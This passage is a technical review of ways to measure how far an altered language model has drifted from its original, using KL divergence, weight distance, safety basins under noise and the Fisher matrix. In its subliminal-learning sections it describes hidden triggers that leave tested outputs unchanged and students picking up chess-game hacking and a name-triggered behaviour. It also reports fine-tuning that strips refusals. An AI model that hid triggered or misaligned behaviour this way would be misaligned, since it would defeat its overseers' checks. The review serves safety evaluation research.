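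They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, on maths problems, chemistry questions or software tool use. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with seven billion weights, to pick up a can in a simulator. They measured the language model's forgetting on six benchmarks unrelated to the new tasks: HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), MMLU (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), IFEval (following instructions) and HumanEval (programming). They measured the robot model's forgetting by having it open and close drawers. Across dozens of training runs with different settings, RL improved performance on the new task and left performance on old tasks nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task but reduced performance on old tasks much more, especially after training on maths.

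Because such runs take a lot of compute, Shenfeld and colleagues also built a toy version, ParityMNIST. A small network is given an image of a handwritten digit and must output a digit of the same parity, so any even digit is correct for an image of a 4. They first trained the network on this task together with FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. Then they trained it further on parity alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Across about 500 runs per method, counting checkpoints partway through training, a single quadratic curve in the KL fit the forgetting in both RL and supervised runs, with an R² of 0.96. For the language models, R² was 0.71.

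An intervention shows that this is more than a correlation. For each image, the researchers found the correct labelling closest in KL to the network's original answers. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL did. The supervised training method was the same as before, so the difference came from the target labels.

They also tried other predictors on the toy network:

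| Predictor of forgetting | R² |
|---|---|
| KL from the original to the new model | 0.96 |
| KL from the new to the original model | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, weighted by the Fisher matrix | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| Activation change, Euclidean | 0.55 |
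| Activation change, sum of absolute values | 0.52 |

(The spectral norm is the most that a change to a weight matrix can stretch an input. The Fisher matrix measures how strongly each weight change affects the output probabilities, and the researchers computed it on inputs from the old task.)

Shenfeld and colleagues give no figure for two other candidates, the sparsity and the rank of the update. Earlier work reported that RL changes only a few weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to 16-bit rounding, which erases many of RL's small updates. When they trained in a 32-bit format, the sparsity disappeared and performance was identical. Every method changed the weight matrices at full rank, so rank couldn't explain why some models forgot more than others.

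Total variation gives the best guarantee on tested prompts, but it is a worse predictor than KL for other tasks. One possible reason is that total variation can't exceed 1. Suppose the original network is certain of a label, and the new network's probability for it falls from 1% to 0.01%. Total variation barely changes, from 0.99 to 0.9999, but KL doubles from 4.6 to 9.2 nats. KL can therefore keep changing with further training after total variation has nearly reached its limit.

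The paper also explains why RL tends to stay close to the original model. Let p(S) be the original model's probability of giving a correct answer. For any new model q that is always correct,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_S) − ln p(S),

where p_S is the original model restricted to its correct answers. The last term doesn't depend on q, so the nearest perfect model is p_S itself, which keeps the original's relative preferences among correct answers. If the original labels an even image "4" with probability 0.4, "0" with probability 0.2 and an odd digit otherwise, the nearest perfect model gives "4" two-thirds of the time and "0" one-third, at a KL of 0.51 nats. Supervised training that maps every even image to "0" ends at 1.61 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the nearest perfect model, but under assumptions that neural networks don't generally satisfy.

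### A weaker relation in a second study

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found in *Retaining by Doing* that RL causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but in their experiments KL predicted forgetting less well. They trained four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion weights on following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown), and averaged the loss over the tasks they had not trained on. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL and this average loss was 0.52, so a linear fit accounts for only 27% of the variation.

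Chen and colleagues' figures for the two smallest models suggest that KL distinguishes RL from supervised fine-tuning but doesn't help rank supervised versions by how much they forget. In all six combinations of model and task, RL had both the smallest KL and the least forgetting. Chen and colleagues also ran two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on a larger model's answers and one on the model's own correct answers. Of these two, the version with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six combinations.

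KL is an even less reliable guide to losses when comparing different tasks. The 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model lost 14.0 points at a KL of 3.0 when it learned MMLU from its own answers, but only 0.9 points at a KL of 34.9 when it learned Countdown by RL. Reply length could explain part of this difference, since KL adds up over tokens, and an estimate from 100 examples is noisy. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports an RL model that retained more of its earlier ability than a supervised one despite a larger KL. A developer therefore couldn't take a safe KL limit from one task and apply it to another.

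Both main studies measured lost capability rather than lost alignment. The closest test of alignment in *RL's Razor* is TruthfulQA. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, in their average but reported no separate correlation for them. A model can keep its capabilities and lose its refusals, as several of Kadadekar's quantized copies did, so a measure that predicts lost capability well may predict lost refusals poorly.

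### Subliminal learning

Training one model to match another on one kind of prompt can also bring it closer to that model on an unrelated kind. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and then have it continue sequences of numbers. They filter out anything that refers to the trait and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student then tends to name the owl as its favourite animal, although it was fine-tuned only on numbers.

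The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or chains of reasoning, and students could acquire misaligned behaviour in the same way. In the original experiments, the effect was strong in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and less consistent in open-weight ones. It depended on the student and teacher sharing a base model, so a preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for example.

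Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. It assumes that the teacher and the student start from the same weights, that the teacher moves only a short way from them, and that the student takes one small step of gradient descent towards the teacher's outputs. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate the core of the argument. Let Δ be the teacher's weight change, and let J be the matrix of slopes that gives the change in outputs, on the training prompts, for a small change in weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

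δ = η JᵀJΔ,

where η is a positive step size. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, take the dot product of the two changes:

Δ · δ = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training prompts are about. If the teacher acquired its trait through a small gradient step on some loss, then Δ points straight downhill on that loss. To first order, the student's step also lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

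In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) express the student's change on the hidden task as the product of two matrices, one built from the student's slopes and the other from both models' slopes. When the models share their starting weights, the second matrix is the transpose of the first, so the change cannot be in the wrong direction. This is not guaranteed when the starting weights differ.

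A model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, illustrates both the theorem and its limits. Its output on the training prompts is w₁ + w₂, and its behaviour on one unseen prompt depends on w₁ alone. The teacher raises w₁ by 0.2. To match the teacher on the training prompts, the student must raise the sum by 0.2, and gradient descent splits this increase equally between the weights. The student's w₁ therefore rises by 0.1, which gives it half of the teacher's change on the unseen prompt.

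Now suppose that the unseen behaviour depends on w₁ − w₂, and that the teacher raises w₁ by 0.1 and lowers w₂ by 0.1. The sum w₁ + w₂ doesn't change, so the student learns nothing, even though the teacher's behaviour on the unseen prompt has shifted by 0.2. Here JΔ is 0, and the theorem's lower bound of zero holds with equality. A well-hidden trigger likewise doesn't change any of the outputs that anyone compares.

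### Tests of the shared start

Real training takes many steps, but the theorem covers only the first. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) follows the whole process in a small digit classifier. The teacher and student started from the same weights. The teacher learned to recognise digits, while the student learned only to copy three of the teacher's outputs that had nothing to do with digits, on images of random noise. The student reached 55% accuracy on real digits, where guessing gives about 10%. On 78% of the steps, its update also pointed towards better digit recognition, though only slightly.

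The researchers then repeated the training but removed the part of each update that helped with digits. Accuracy fell to 10%, yet the KL from the teacher on the spare outputs followed a curve visually indistinguishable from the first student's. Both students started from the teacher's initial weights and matched its outputs about equally well, but only the first had acquired its ability with digits. This is a small and artificial case, but it shows that a shared start and close outputs on some inputs don't guarantee similar behavior on others.

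Zhang and Chen found a similar gap without tampering with the updates. They trained classical networks on both digits and clothing, then retrained a copy of each, the teacher, to confuse trousers with sandals. They trained a student, starting from the unaltered network, to match the teacher's outputs on digits only. In a narrow network, the student's confusion rate was on average 41% of the teacher's. The share was smaller in wider networks and about zero in convolutional networks, which process an image patch by patch. The choice of prompts therefore matters even when two models start with identical weights.

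Language models give stronger evidence that the starting point matters, although two models don't need to share it exactly. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used versions of Pythia-160M, a small research model, that differed in initial weights, training data order, or both. They trained students on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal, then counted the students that were more likely to name that animal than any control student was.

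| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those, points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same trained model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Some transfer occurred in every row, so shared initial weights aren't necessary for it. They also aren't enough for a large effect, because two models with the same initial weights drift apart when they see their training data in a different order, and most of the transfer disappears. In OLMo, a second family of models, the median gain was 9.6 points for the same trained model and between 2.1 and 3.4 otherwise, and shared initial weights gave no advantage over a shared training corpus. Transfer seems to depend on how similar the two models are when the student starts to learn, rather than on whether they once had the same weights.

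*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports an even wider gap between model families. Qwen2.5-7B, instructed to love cats, wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent. Each setting had only one run, but smaller repeats showed the same gap.

Blank and colleagues' explanation is that the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activations by a roughly constant vector, and the student learns to add a similar vector to its own. Part of the vector's effect on the teacher's numbers is specific to the teacher, so a model with different internals can learn little from those numbers.

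The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks (the rank sets how many independent directions a weight update can use) and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. A Qwen student trained with Qwen's default system prompt named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when that prompt was present and in 12.9% when the system prompt was empty, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues did obtain transfer in Pythia-160M when they trained all the weights, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on LoRA. But the wolf result suggests that it may reach only unseen prompts that share some context with the training data.

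Most of these traits are harmless preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a trait closer to alignment. They steered a teacher to cheat at chess by hacking the game, then trained students from the same base model on its number sequences. The students tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on numbers that included neither names nor French answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of those with male names. So training a student to match a teacher's outputs on unrelated data can transfer part of a triggered behaviour, at least when both start from the same model.

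### Combining outputs and weights

These experiments suggest that closeness on a narrow set of prompts extends further when two models are also close in weights. But the theorem describes a student moving towards its teacher, whereas a developer usually has a copy that has moved away from the original and still matches it on the tested prompts. The copy may have moved in exactly the directions that those prompts don't reveal, as in the example with w₁ − w₂.

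Subliminal learning is another reason for caution, because it shows that small differences on tested prompts can accompany large ones elsewhere. Schrodi and colleagues, as described by Nief and colleagues, found that a teacher with a favourite animal and the ordinary model differ at only a few token positions in their number sequences. A tester who compared the two on numbers would find them nearly alike, although their answers about animals are very different. Training a student on the teacher's numbers is enough to give it the same preference. In emergent misalignment, where narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave broadly, the change on other prompts is harmful.

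For untested prompts, the evidence favours using both the KL from the original model, measured over as wide a range of prompts as possible, and the distance between the models' weights. Unlike KL, the weight distance doesn't depend on which prompts the tester chose. If it is zero, the two models have the same reply probabilities on every prompt, including those with a trigger.

This evidence is weak. The KL results concern forgotten skills, and they are inconsistent about how well KL predicts even those. The subliminal-learning results mostly compare a model with itself or with a different model, so they provide little evidence on whether a weight change of 1% is safer than one of 5%. On the toy network in *RL's Razor*, weight change alone was a poor predictor of forgetting. None of these studies tested whether adding weight distance to KL improves predictions of lost refusals, which a developer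 would need to know.

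## Distance between weights, and what random noise shows

A developer can compute the distance between two models' weights without running either model, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's choice of prompts. Small random changes to the weights usually leave refusal almost unchanged, but much smaller changes made by training can destroy it. A small weight distance is therefore reassuring only if the change was random.

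### Four measures of a weight change

Let Δ be the list of differences between the altered model's weights and the original's. The Euclidean distance, ‖Δ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The relative distance is ‖Δ‖ divided by the length of the original weights, ‖θ‖, so 0.01 means a change of 1%. A layer-normalized distance is computed the same way but separately for each layer, because a change that is tiny compared with the whole model may be large compared with one layer.

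Because the spectral norm, ‖ΔW‖₂, is the most that a change ΔW to a layer's weight matrix can stretch an input, every input x satisfies

‖ΔW x‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ · ‖x‖.

Two changes of equal Euclidean length can have very different spectral norms. Suppose a layer is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, and random noise changes each entry by about s. The Euclidean length of the change is 4,096s, but its spectral norm is only about 128s, because the many small changes mostly cancel out for any given input. A rank-one change of the same length is concentrated in a single pattern, so its spectral norm is 4,096s and it can alter the layer's output 32 times as much as the noise. Fine-tuning can produce such concentrated changes, and LoRA restricts the change to a low rank.

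Changes to successive layers can also compound. *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (2020) proposes a distance built from the product of the relative changes in each layer. If each of 32 layers in a plain chain alters its output by up to 1%, the total change can reach 1.01³² − 1, or about 37%. At 10% per layer, it can reach about 2,000%.

### Large distances between identical models

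Consider a network with one input x, one hidden unit and two weights, a and b:

output = b · max(0, a · x).

If both weights start at 1, multiplying a by 100 and dividing b by 100 leaves the output the same for every x, because max(0, 100x) is 100 · max(0, x). But it moves the weights by 99, which is 70 times their original length of 1.4.

A tiny change to the rescaled network's weights can also have a large effect. Changing b from 0.01 to 0 moves the weights by only about 0.01% of their length, but it makes the output zero for every input. A layer-normalized distance handles this case better because it counts the change as 100% of the second layer. However, it still gives a huge distance between the original and rescaled networks, even though they compute the same function.

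Reordering hidden units has a similar effect. Take a network with two hidden units,

output = 5 · max(0, x) + 2 · max(0, −x),

and swap the units, together with the weights that lead into and out of them. The sum doesn't change, but the weights move by 5.1, or 92% of their original length of 5.6. Transformers allow such reorderings in their feed-forward layers, and some of their weight matrices also allow rescaling.

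A large weight distance therefore doesn't always mean different behaviour. This matters most for models trained separately, because a fine-tuned copy starts from the original's weights and nothing in its training particularly favours reordering them. For such copies, it matters more whether a small distance is safe.

### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random noise to four open-weight chat models with seven or eight billion weights: Vicuna-7B-v1.5, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2, and the chat versions of LLaMA2 and LLaMA3. They drew a random direction, scaled the part in each layer to match the length of that layer's weights, and multiplied the result by a number α between −0.5 and 0.5. At α = 0.1, every layer moves by 10% of its length. At each α they tested, they gave the model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set,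 and searched the replies for stock refusal phrases.

Near the original weights, all four models refused about as often as before, but further out, refusal collapsed over a short distance. Peng and colleagues named the region where refusal stayed steady the safety basin. They found a similar shape with a second set of harmful prompts and with LLaMAGuard 2, a model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe. The 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion-weight version.

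They describe the drop as like a step function, but they tested only 20 steps along each direction, about 0.05 apart in α, so a smooth slope up to 0.05 wide would look the same. A steadily falling margin also produces a plateau followed by a drop. Their settings amounted to greedy decoding, which makes each prompt switch abruptly from refusal to compliance.

The keyword check also exaggerates the danger at the far ends. At α = ±0.5, LLaMA2 wrote gibberish, which the check counts as compliance because it contains no refusal phrase. At α = −0.25 the danger was real, because the model correctly solved a math problem about a company's spending and also began a tutorial on spreading computer viruses. At α = +0.25 it refused to help with viruses but called the math problem unclear. These results come from only one prompt of each kind, but they suggest that the edge of the basin is closer in some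 directions than in others.

The flat region may not extend to prompts designed to defeat refusal. LLaMA2 complied with four of six such "jailbreak" prompts, and some slightly perturbed copies complied with far fewer. Attackers had tuned these prompts against the original weights, so even a small random change to the weights could stop them from working.

### Predicting damage from the basin

Peng and colleagues measure the basin with a score called VISAGE, which averages 100 minus the percentage of harmful prompts that get past the model, over values of α from −0.5 to 0.5 in three random directions. It leaves out points where every prompt gets past, so it mainly measures the basin's depth. A model that refused every harmful prompt up to α = ±0.1 and none beyond would score 100, as would one that refused them all up to ±0.4 and none beyond.

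VISAGE is meant to predict how badly fine-tuning will damage a model's safety. To test it, LLaMA2 (VISAGE score 85.32) and Vicuna (73.26) were fine-tuned on up to 100 harmful examples. The table gives the share of 520 AdvBench prompts that the models did not refuse.

| Harmful training examples | LLaMA2-7B-chat | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
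| 100 | 95.4% | 96.7% |

LLaMA2 did stay slightly safer, as its higher score predicted, but with only two models, a random guess would get the ranking right half the time. The gap between the models was never more than four points, while ten examples lowered each model's safety by more than 80 points. A more useful result for a developer is that both models kept refusing nearly everything when the researchers mixed 100 safe examples with the 100 harmful ones.

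The score is less certain than its two decimal places suggest. The paper reports 73.26 for Vicuna-7B-v1.5 in one table and 77.37 in another, both with the default system prompt. Both values are below LLaMA2's, so the prediction still holds. The choice of system prompt can also change a ranking. Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 scores higher than Vicuna when each uses its default prompt (82.04 against 77.37), but lower when both use LLaMA2's (73.69 against 81.62). Removing the prompt from an older version of Mistral cut its score from 74.11 to 20.78, even though the weights were the same.

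Later papers have nonetheless adopted VISAGE. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses it to compare methods of repairing fine-tuned models. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) presents the link between high VISAGE scores and resistance to harmful fine-tuning as established, although evidence from two models is not enough to establish it.

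### Basins for other abilities

Peng and colleagues thought the basin was specific to safety. When they tested LLaMA2 on algebra, history and foreign policy, its scores changed gradually as the noise grew, and in two of the three subjects a perturbed copy matched or slightly outperformed the original.

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025; not the group behind *Retaining by Doing*) found basins for general knowledge, mathematics and coding as well as for refusal. They attribute their disagreement with the earlier study to scoring. They say that study judged capability by the probabilities the model gave to answers, which change smoothly. They instead had the model write out its answers and marked each one right or wrong, as a refusal test does. When they scored by probabilities, they also got a smooth curve. Much of the contrast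 between safety and capability may therefore come from the scoring method.

Chen and colleagues added noise with the same standard deviation to every weight instead of scaling it by layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusal of AdvBench prompts stayed at 100% up to a noise level of 0.001. The mathematics score stayed at 84% and the general-knowledge score at 76% up to 0.0015. The coding score fell more slowly at first, from 88% with no noise to 80% at 0.003, then dropped to 45% at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006. In Mistral's eight-billion-weight model, the safety basin, meaning the range of noise over which safety holds, was much narrower than the one for general knowledge, whereas in Llama and Qwen the two were about the same width.

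Basins also grow with model size. The 0.5-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 had no clear basin, while the 32-billion-weight version had a basin nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion-weight version. If the trend continues, larger models will tolerate more random noise. But the evidence comes from one model family, and nobody has published such curves for the largest commercial models.

Not every experiment finds a range of noise that leaves the refusal rate unchanged. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added noise to all the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured the share of harmful requests for which its reply didn't begin with a refusal. That share rose from 13.3% without noise to 16.3%, 21.7% and 28.3% at noise levels of 1, 1.5 and 2, in units that the paper doesn't define. Because the model already failed to refuse some requests without noise, it probably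 had many others near the boundary between refusing and answering. When such requests switch at different noise levels, the average changes gradually.

The result also depended on the judge. For Qwen2-7B at the highest noise level, the share of replies without an opening refusal rose from 33.3% to 39.9%, but the share that a harm classifier flagged fell from 29.7% to 24.9%, probably because noise makes a model worse at giving harmful help as well as at refusing.

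Noise that looks harmless on average can still change particular skills. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to the weights of Qwen2.5 models and found many copies that improved on one task but got worse at others. Such copies were more common around larger models. They concluded that specialists for many tasks lie close to a large model's weights. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains, but matched or beat them on most reasoning tasks by adding a random bias to the output logits without changing the weights. The gains may therefore come from trying varied outputs and keeping the best, rather than from anything special about the nearby weights.

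### Misaligned models under noise

A model that has learned to misbehave could be just as stable under noise as one that hasn't, so a wide basin doesn't show that the behaviour inside it is good. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had hoped that misaligned models would be less stable. It reasoned that a model engaged in elaborate strategy might change its behaviour more when someone disturbs its weights.

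The researchers used POSER, a benchmark of deliberately misaligned models and aligned ones for comparison. They shifted each model's weights in random directions until the KL divergence from its original outputs reached a target such as 0.01 nats. A more sensitive model reaches the target with a smaller shift. On average, the misaligned models' outputs changed slightly less than the aligned models' for the same amount of noise. The researchers had expected the opposite, and the difference was too small to identify individual misaligned models well.

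Noise added to the models' internal activations did separate the two groups. At high noise levels, the misaligned models' outputs changed more, as POSER had found. EleutherAI then restricted the weight noise to the same layer as the activation noise, but the two methods still gave very different results. It also tried using weight noise to spot anomalous inputs. The better version of this method scored 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.76 for the best method based on activations. The group has no current plans to continue this work.

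### Flat on average, steep in the worst direction

Chen and colleagues also used gradient steps to search for the direction of weight change that hurt a model most. In that direction, performance on every ability had collapsed completely in every model by the shortest distance they plotted, even though the same models had wide basins in random directions.

The two findings are compatible because a random change spreads its length over an enormous number of directions. In a model with seven billion weights, noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 per weight has a total length of about 0.003 × √7,000,000,000, or 251, but it typically moves the model by only 0.003 along any one direction chosen in advance. If refusal collapses when the weights move more than 0.03 along one particular direction, random noise would have to be ten standard deviations from its average along that direction to cause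 the collapse, which in practice never happens. A deliberate change along that direction needs a length of only 0.03, about 8,400 times shorter than the noise. Testing noisy copies of the model is therefore unlikely to reveal the danger, however many are tested.

A theorem turns the noise test into a guarantee for every direction, but the guarantee shrinks accordingly. Chen and colleagues adapted it from randomized smoothing, a method for making image classifiers robust. Instead of the model itself, consider its average score, G(θ), when someone adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. Then for any two models,

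|G(θ) − G(θ′)| ≤ ‖θ − θ′‖ / (σ√(2π)).

One proof uses total variation. The noisy copies of the two models form two bell-shaped distributions in weight space, with the same width but different centres. The total variation between these distributions is at most the right-hand side, and it limits the change in the average score just as it does for two models' replies. The argument doesn't depend on what the network does. With noise, the average score has finite sensitivity to the weights, even if the original model's score does not.

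With σ = 0.003, the bound gives no guarantee beyond a distance of about 0.0075. A sharper version uses the noisy model's initial score. If the noisy model refuses 90% of harmful requests, the theorem guarantees that it still refuses at least 61% after any weight change of length 0.003, but only 2% after one of length 0.01. The paper gives σ for Qwen2.5-7B's safety basin as 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 in different places. With σ = 0.03, the guarantee at a distance of 0.01 would be 83%.

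All these figures apply to the noisy model, so a developer who wanted the guarantee would have to deploy the model with noise in its weights. Noise at σ = 0.003 would already lower Qwen2.5-7B's score on the coding test by about eight points.

### Random changes and trained ones

A noise test gives real assurance about random changes to a model's weights. If a developer tests 300 randomly perturbed copies and every one refuses often enough, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such copies would refuse too rarely. Chen and colleagues used similar reasoning with 100,000 samples to conclude, with 99% confidence, that at least 90% of random directions left Qwen2.5-7B's refusals unchanged at their stated noise level of 0.01. Such a result holds only for the prompts, judge and noise distribution used in the test. Random hardware faults and rounding errors may resemble this noise, but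 people rarely alter a model by adding random numbers to its weights.

Fine-tuning follows the gradient of a loss, so its direction is anything but random. Chen and colleagues measured how far several alterations of Qwen2.5-7B had moved its weights:

| Model compared with Qwen2.5-7B | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on harmful AdvBench examples | 0.071 |
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca (general instructions), low learning rate | 0.25 |
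| Fine-tuned on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| The base model, before instruction training | 26 |
| Official long-context version | 152 |
| Copy with random noise of 0.003 per weight | 251 |

The harmful fine-tune is over 2,000 times closer to the original than the long-context version is. Yet refusal collapsed quickly along the direction of the harmful fine-tuning, as the model learned to begin its replies with "Sure, here is". Along the direction to the long-context version, refusal was about as stable as under random noise. The base model is also well inside the basin by distance, although it lacks the later training that taught the original to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If an alignment score can change that much over a distance of 26, the basin's width of 251 in random directions can't be a safe limit for training.

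None of the trained models in the table falls within the region of about 0.01 that the paper describes as guaranteed. Even with the most favorable of the paper's three noise levels, the theorem would guarantee only 14% refusal at the distance of the harmful fine-tune.

These distances suggest that harmful fine-tuning barely moves a model, but in a direction where its safety basin is extremely narrow, whereas Peng and colleagues describe it as dragging the model out of the basin. Chen and colleagues also saw this narrowing with two sets of coding examples, one secure and the other with hidden security flaws. The safety basin was much narrower along the direction of the insecure examples, while the general-knowledge basin was about equally wide along both.

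They still expect ordinary fine-tuning to do less harm than random noise, because its purpose is to improve the model. Their own measurements are evidence against this for weight changes of equal length. They trained small GPT-2 models in several ways, including one that adds noise during training to widen the basin. In the noise-trained model, which was the most robust, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.035 raised the loss on its original training text from 3.11 to 3.52. Fine-tuning on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, raised it to 6.69 at a hundredth of that distance. A conventionally trained model forgot more, with its loss reaching 8.53, so a wider basin may help even though its width isn't a safe distance for fine-tuning. These models had 127 million weights, and the experiment measured text prediction, not refusal.

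*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that training can also start out harmlessly and then turn towards a damaging direction. A developer who uses weight distance for trained changes therefore has to consider the direction of the change as well as its length.

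## Weighting each weight change by its effect on outputs

The Fisher matrix gives the KL divergence that a small weight change causes in the model's outputs, so it measures how much each direction in weight space affects them. This connects the distance between weights to the distance between outputs, and through that to the alignment score.

### The Fisher matrix

As before, θ denotes the original weights and Δ the change to them. For a reply y, let g be the list of slopes of ln p(y), one for each weight. If Δ is small,

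KL(original‖altered) ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the average of g gᵀ.

F is a square table with a row and a column for every weight. Its entry Fᵢⱼ is the product of slopes i and j, averaged over a chosen set of prompts and, for each prompt, over replies sampled from the original model. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so ΔᵀFΔ is a single number, the sum of ΔᵢFᵢⱼΔⱼ over all pairs of weights. This number equals the average of (g · Δ)², where g · Δ is roughly how much the weight change Δ shifts a reply's log-probability.

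To derive the formula, start from the definition of KL as the average of ln p(y; θ) − ln p(y; θ + Δ), and expand the second logarithm in powers of Δ:

ln p(y; θ + Δ) = ln p(y; θ) + g · Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ + terms of third order and higher,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The first-order term vanishes because the probabilities always add up to 1, so a weight change can only move probability from some replies to others. In symbols, g = ∇p/p, so its average is Σ p · (∇p/p) = Σ ∇p = ∇1 = 0. The second-order term doesn't vanish. H equals ∇²p/p − g gᵀ, and the ∇²p/p part averages to zero for the same reason as before, which leaves −F. KL subtracts this logarithm, so the sign flips and the result is ½ ΔᵀFΔ.

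*Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) gives a similar derivation line by line. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) adds that the KL in the opposite direction has the same second-order term, so KL is nearly symmetric for small changes.

Suppose a model has only two weights and F is diagonal with entries 100 and 0.01. A step of length 0.1 along the first weight gives a KL divergence of about ½ · 100 · 0.1² = 0.5 nats. The same step along the second gives about ½ · 0.01 · 0.1² = 0.00005 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the first step could change a score by up to 50 percentage points and the second by at most half a percentage point, although their Euclidean lengths are equal.

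The natural distance is √(ΔᵀFΔ), which we can call the Fisher length of the change. For small changes it equals the square root of twice the KL divergence, so Pinsker's inequality limits the change in any score between 0 and 1 to half the Fisher length. We therefore know without any testing that the sensitivity is at most ½. For example, a Fisher length of 0.02 allows the score to change by at most about 0.01.

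### Steps that are too large

The formula uses the slopes at the original weights, so it can fail badly once the model has moved away from them. In the earlier example, a model chooses between refusing and complying, with a margin of +40 in favour of refusal. If p is the probability of refusal, the Fisher matrix for the margin is the single number p(1 − p), which here is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. If the margin falls from +40 to −40, the formula gives a KL of about 10⁻¹⁴ nats. The true KL is 40 nats, because the model has gone from almost always refusing to almost always complying.

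The local formula is therefore most misleading when the model is most certain to refuse. It also gives an even smaller number than KL while the margin is falling, so it can't provide the early warning that KL didn't.

Something similar seems to happen in real models. Guo, Chen and colleagues (*When Safety Routing Breaks*, 2026) trained chat models further to refuse harmful requests. This reduced the largest eigenvalue of F (the sensitivity of outputs to weight changes in the most sensitive direction) about a hundredfold in most layers, measured on prompts from the same safety training set. By the local formula, refusal should have become much harder to disturb. But when they fine-tuned all the weights of the Llama-3.1-8B version on 100 ordinary instructions, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 0% to 59.6%. Without the extra safety training, the share rose from 6.2% to 75.4%.

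After this fine-tuning, the largest eigenvalue in one part of the last layer was 11.2 times as large as before. Guo and colleagues treat this sharpening as the reason refusal fails, but it could also be a result, since p(1 − p) rises as a model becomes less certain to refuse. Either way, F changes a lot during fairly short training.

### Rescaled copies and chosen prompts

The rescaling that makes Euclidean distance unreliable does not affect the Fisher length. In the network b · max(0, a · x), with both weights equal to 1, lowering b by 0.01 reduces the output by 1%. In the rescaled copy, where a is 100 and b is 0.01, lowering b by 0.0001 has the same effect. The Euclidean length of this step is a hundred times smaller, but the output's slope with respect to b is a hundred times larger, so the Fisher length is the same.

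In general, let J be the matrix that converts small steps in the original weights into steps in the rescaled ones. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, show that F becomes J⁻ᵀFJ⁻¹ and Δ becomes JΔ, so the J's cancel and ΔᵀFΔ stays the same. They caution that the diagonal estimates of F used in practice keep this property only approximately. *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017) uses the same property to define a measure of network complexity that rescaling can't change.

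The formula still doesn't give zero for the distance between the original network and its rescaled copy, because moving from one to the other changes a by 99, which is too large a step for the formula. To get zero, we have to move along the curve on which a · b stays at 1, recompute F at each small step, and add up the Fisher lengths. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) points out that the length of each small step depends only on the outputs, and here the outputs never change. The limit of half the Fisher length also holds for a path of any length measured this way. But measuring the path to a fine-tuned model requires computing F at many points between the two models.

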